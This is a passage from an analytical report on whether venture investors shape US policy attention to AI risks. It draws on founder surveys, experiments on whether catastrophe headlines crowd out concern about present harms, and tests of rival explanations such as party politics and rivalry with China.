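It is hard to tell whether founders learn their opinions from investors or already agree with them. The best evidence predates ChatGPT. *Predispositions and the Political Behavior of American Economic Elites* (Broockman, Ferenstein and Malhotra, 2019) uses a February 2017 survey of founders and chief executives from Crunchbase, a database of technology companies. Of the 4,245 people approached, 691 (16%) replied, and the paper analyses the 603 replies from US citizens and residents.

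Asked to pick one of four statements, 60.1% of the founders said that the government should not tightly regulate business but should tax the wealthy to fund social programmes. Among donors, 34.7% of Democrats and 20.9% of Republicans chose that statement. About 82% of the founders supported universal healthcare even if it meant higher taxes, and the same share wanted the government to make it easier to fire workers.

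This is close to Vinod Khosla's position on AI, which accepts redistribution but opposes aggressive regulation. It also suggests how someone could take job loss seriously and still oppose any rule that slowed automation.

Broockman and colleagues then tested whether founders were just defending their own industry. They asked some people whether it was fair for Uber to raise fares when demand is high, and asked others whether it was fair for florists to raise prices on holidays. Among founders, 93% approved of Uber's pricing and 96% approved of the florists', so founders seem to trust markets even where they have nothing to gain. Most Democrats and Republicans in the general public thought the florists were being unfair.

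A survey of Stanford University students in March 2018 suggests that this outlook starts early. Computer science students were less supportive of regulation than biology students, although few could yet have had a company or an investor. This result supports the idea that investors find founders who already share their views. It doesn't rule out influence by investors, because Stanford students study in Silicon Valley and may hope for venture funding.

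The researchers surveyed founders, not venture capitalists, and didn't ask about the three AI risks. No later survey of similar size appears to have asked either group about them. An anonymous survey of founders before and after they raised money would be a much better test of investors' influence.

### Does talk of catastrophe crowd out other harms?

Some critics say that investors dismiss the risk of catastrophe to avoid regulation, while others say that investors encourage talk of it to distract people from present harms. Both could be true of different investors, but the second claim requires that attention to catastrophe reduces attention to present harms.

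Hoes and Gilardi tested this in three experiments with news headlines between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third had 4,800 Americans. Participants read five headlines with short summaries about AI catastrophe, AI's immediate harms or its benefits, except for a control group that read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in writing wouldn't affect the results.

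The table shows how ratings by people who read about catastrophe differed from the control group's. Immediate harms included bias, misinformation and job loss.

| Rating | Scale | First experiment | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's ability to cause catastrophe | 1–5 | +0.28 | Not comparable | +0.25 |
| AI's ability to cause immediate harms | 1–5 | +0.18 | Not comparable | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | 1–10 | Not asked | +0.36 | +0.07 |
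| Impact of immediate harms | 1–10 | Not asked | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only the fall of 0.42 points in the second experiment suggests distraction. It narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance after a correction for the large number of tests, and it didn't recur in the larger third experiment. Of the increases in concern about immediate harms, only the one in the first experiment was significant after the same correction. The safest conclusion is that reading about catastrophe had no consistent effect on concern about immediate harms.

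The results may not apply to legislators, whose time is limited. If a committee holds ten hearings on AI each year and gives four to catastrophe, six remain for jobs, market power and everything else. It could also respond to public concern by adding four hearings, which would leave ten for the other subjects. Similarly, a foundation can fund research on a new subject by moving an existing budget or by attracting donors who would not have given to the old subject.

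*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same distinction, noting that the experiments do not show what happens to institutions' agendas, funding and regulatory attention. To study funding, researchers could compare what funders spent on present harms before and after they began supporting work on catastrophe, and check whether spending changed in the same way at similar funders that never supported such work.

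Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, examine the distraction argument step by step. In their version, talk of existential risk has four effects:

- It increases hype and investment.
- It lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they argue for self-regulation.
- It lets companies steer public discussion towards future dangers.
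- It leads politicians to write laws about future systems.

If it has these effects, the argument concludes, it distracts from the harms AI causes now.

For each effect, they ask whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone. They find most of the argument unsupported. For instance, they think that ChatGPT attracted the investment and that rapid development then led to more worry about existential risk. They also point out that Governor Newsom signed bills on deepfakes while vetoing SB 1047.

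They concede that some distraction is possible, and their evidence is limited. Newsom is only one politician, and steady attention to present harms doesn't show how much attention they would have received otherwise. Risto Uuk also works for the Future of Life Institute, which has an interest in the answer. Still, people who claim that concern about catastrophe crowds out other risks have yet to show that it took particular hearings, grants or staff away from work on those risks.

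### Five other explanations

Other causes could produce the same pattern of attention as investor influence. The table gives an observation that would favour each of them.

| Explanation | Observation that would favour it over investor influence |
|---|---|
| The labs' commercial interests | Officials side with the labs when labs and investors disagree |
| Rivalry with China | Officials oppose rules that would slow AI down but accept rules that wouldn't |
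| Party politics | Attention changes when control of Congress changes, while investors keep spending as before |
| Real incidents | Attention jumps just after an incident, even in countries with few venture investors |
| Rising capability | Attention grows as models improve, whatever investors do |

The campaign to override state AI laws can't be used to separate investors' influence from that of the labs' commercial interests, because Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI and Google lobbied on the same side. The calls to slow down in September 2026 offer a better test, since the heads of several labs asked for limits that Sacks and some other investors opposed. So far Congress has passed nothing, as those investors wanted. But Congress often fails to act even when nobody is lobbying against a bill, so a strict law would be stronger evidence about investors' influence than the lack of one.

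Investors and officials both cite rivalry with China when they argue against regulating AI, so it is hard to tell from their speeches who influenced whom. Politicians' reactions to a tax on AI profits to support laid-off workers could help show whether they are sincerely worried about China or dislike regulation in general, provided the tax was small enough not to slow development. Someone concerned only about China could accept it. However, a Republican who opposes most new taxes might reject it without any influence from investors, so the test works best on politicians who usually support such spending.

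**Party politics.** Technology founders' dislike of regulation doesn't come from the Republican Party, although Sacks and Andreessen allied themselves with a Republican president. In the 2017 survey, 75.2% of founders had supported Hillary Clinton for president and only 8.8% had supported Trump. Party could still explain what officials do. Democrats take control of Congress in January, while Leading the Future still has money to spend. If hearings on job loss then become much more common, party control will look more important than the investors' money. Voters' opinions would be a weak explanation for the change, because Labow reports that similar shares of Democrats and Republicans want the government to protect workers.

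Pew asked about concern over AI a month before OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. If Pew repeats the question, as it has done about once a year, a large rise from 52% would suggest that the attack raised concern. Other events could also raise the figure, and the answers don't show which risk people have in mind. AP-NORC asked about human control only after the disclosure, so its poll can't show a change.

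**Rising capability** is the hardest explanation to separate from investor influence, because investors helped pay for the more capable models. AI improved enormously between August 2023 and June 2026, yet general concern stayed flat. The share of adults expecting fewer jobs rose from 64% in 2024 to 71% in 2026, so capability may explain worry about job loss better than it explains concern about AI as a whole.

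Comparing countries would help test investors' influence, because the same models became available across much of the world at about the same time, while venture capitalists are far more powerful in the United States than in most other democracies. If other parliaments gave each of the three risks about the same share of their time as Congress does, that would be evidence against American investors having a large effect on Congress. If they spent much more time on job loss, investors would be one possible reason, along with those countries' stronger trade unions and different welfare systems.
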